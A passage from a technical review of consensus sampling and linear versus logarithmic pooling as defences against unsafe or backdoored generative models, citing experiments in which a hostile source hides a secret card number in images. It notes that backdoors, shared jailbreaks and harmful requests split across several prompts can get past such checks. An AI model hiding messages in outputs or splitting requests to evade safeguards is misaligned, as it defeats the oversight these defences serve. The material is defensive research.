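Their experiments tested the mechanism under favourable conditions. In the first, the outputs were strings of 64 random bits, and a hostile source set 1 to 16 of those bits to encode a secret. One safe source was uniform and the other slightly favoured 1s. The sampler suppressed longer secrets more strongly. It could barely suppress a one-bit secret, because a safe source matches it about half the time by chance.

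The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two sources were ordinary copies of it, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The expected rates, calculated from the setup, are about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, so the experiment had to produce roughly these results. The two ordinary sources had identical distributions, unlike independently trained models. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could also be as high as 12%.

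### Removing abstention, and faults that models share

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it takes the rejected replies that came closest to being accepted and returns the one to which the models outside the s lowest give the most probability. This adds a term to the risk bound:

R·(average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R·ρ

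Here Z is the sum, over all replies, of the average of the s smallest probabilities, and ρ is the risk of the fallback. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows, but if Z is 0.01 and R is 5, the term is 0.95ρ and the fallback's risk dominates. A Z this small means the models overlap little, and in that case the original method would have abstained.

In the paper's simulations, averaged over three settings, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 75.8% of the time and returned a safe model's reply 12.6% of the time. The version without abstention returned a safe model's reply 77.4% of the time. The paper presents this as a large gain in safety, but its "safe rate" counts abstentions as failures. The version without abstention was more useful, and a larger share of its replies came from safe models, but replies from unsafe models also nearly doubled, from about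 12% to 23% of all requests.

No version protects against faults that most of the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger) in more than k − s of the models, while the same jailbreak often works on many. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies panels of language models that agree on incorrect answers to medical questions. Its method decides when to abstain based on how agreement formed over several rounds. When shown counter-evidence, panels usually kept a wrong consensus, abandoning it 14.0 to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3 to 5.5% for a correct one.

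The guarantees also apply to only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright definition used by Vyas and colleagues and still enable verbatim copying. It also notes that the definition gives no guarantee about what a user can extract with many prompts. An attacker could likewise spread a harmful request over several prompts so that no model detects harm in any one of them.

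### The case for linear pooling

The linear pool has none of these complications because, over whole replies, its risk is the weighted average of its components' risks, however the replies are grouped.

The linear pool is also the best of the usual pools at keeping minority views. It gives every reply at least wᵢ times the probability that model i assigns to it, where wᵢ is that model's weight, whatever the other models assign. If a developer combines models that reflect different moral or political outlooks, a logarithmic pool would favour replies that no model strongly rejects, which could remove an outlook that only one model represents. The linear pool would keep expressing that outlook in proportion to the model's weight, which may well be fairer for contested questions with no dangerous answers.

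Lee, Kondor and Ngo compare the linear pool to random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and lets that person decide. They mean this as a criticism, because the chosen model may be very bad for the others. The problem is more serious when the stakes are higher, since a one-in-three chance of a long-winded reply is tolerable but the same chance of a hostile model's reply is not. The linear pool does guarantee the average of its components' risks, but this is poor protection when a single component has a risk close to one.

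The same floor limits how much weak components can raise the linear pool's log loss. Because the pool gives any outcome a probability of at least wᵢ·pᵢ(x), its log loss exceeds that of any component by at most log(1/wᵢ), or 1.10 nats with three equal weights. *Information from coincidences* (2026) pooled GPT-2's next-token distributions from three differently worded prompts for the same question. Over 181 cases about the capitals of countries, geometric averaging had a log loss 0.46 nats higher than arithmetic averaging. One wording worked much better than the others, and the arithmetic average kept more of that wording's advantage.

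### Comparisons on safety benchmarks

No safety benchmark result from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare geometric and arithmetic mixing with the same models, weights and truncation. The closest is in *ALIGNBEAM*, whose method averages probabilities over a truncated list. When protecting Qwen3-8B-Base, the method beat two that combine logits (proxy tuning and top-k contrastive decoding) on five of six adversarial benchmarks. This is weak evidence for arithmetic mixing, because the method also picks the safest of three replies, and the two rival methods subtract one model's logits from another's, so they are not plain logarithmic pools.

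Comparisons on other tasks disagree. The logarithmic pool usually did better in the tests by Chan and colleagues, but arithmetic averaging did better on the capitals task with GPT-2. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* found that two simple ways of matching different models' vocabularies worked well overall with averaged probabilities but sometimes failed catastrophically with products. This is probably because a badly matched token gets almost no probability from one model, which makes the product close to zero even if the other models favor that token.

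A useful safety test would combine one helpful model and one harmless model and change only the pooling rule. It should count harmful replies and needless refusals separately, and include prompts for which both models assign a small probability to a harmful reply. Measuring only refusal rates could make the logarithmic pool look safe while missing the cases where renormalising does the most harm.
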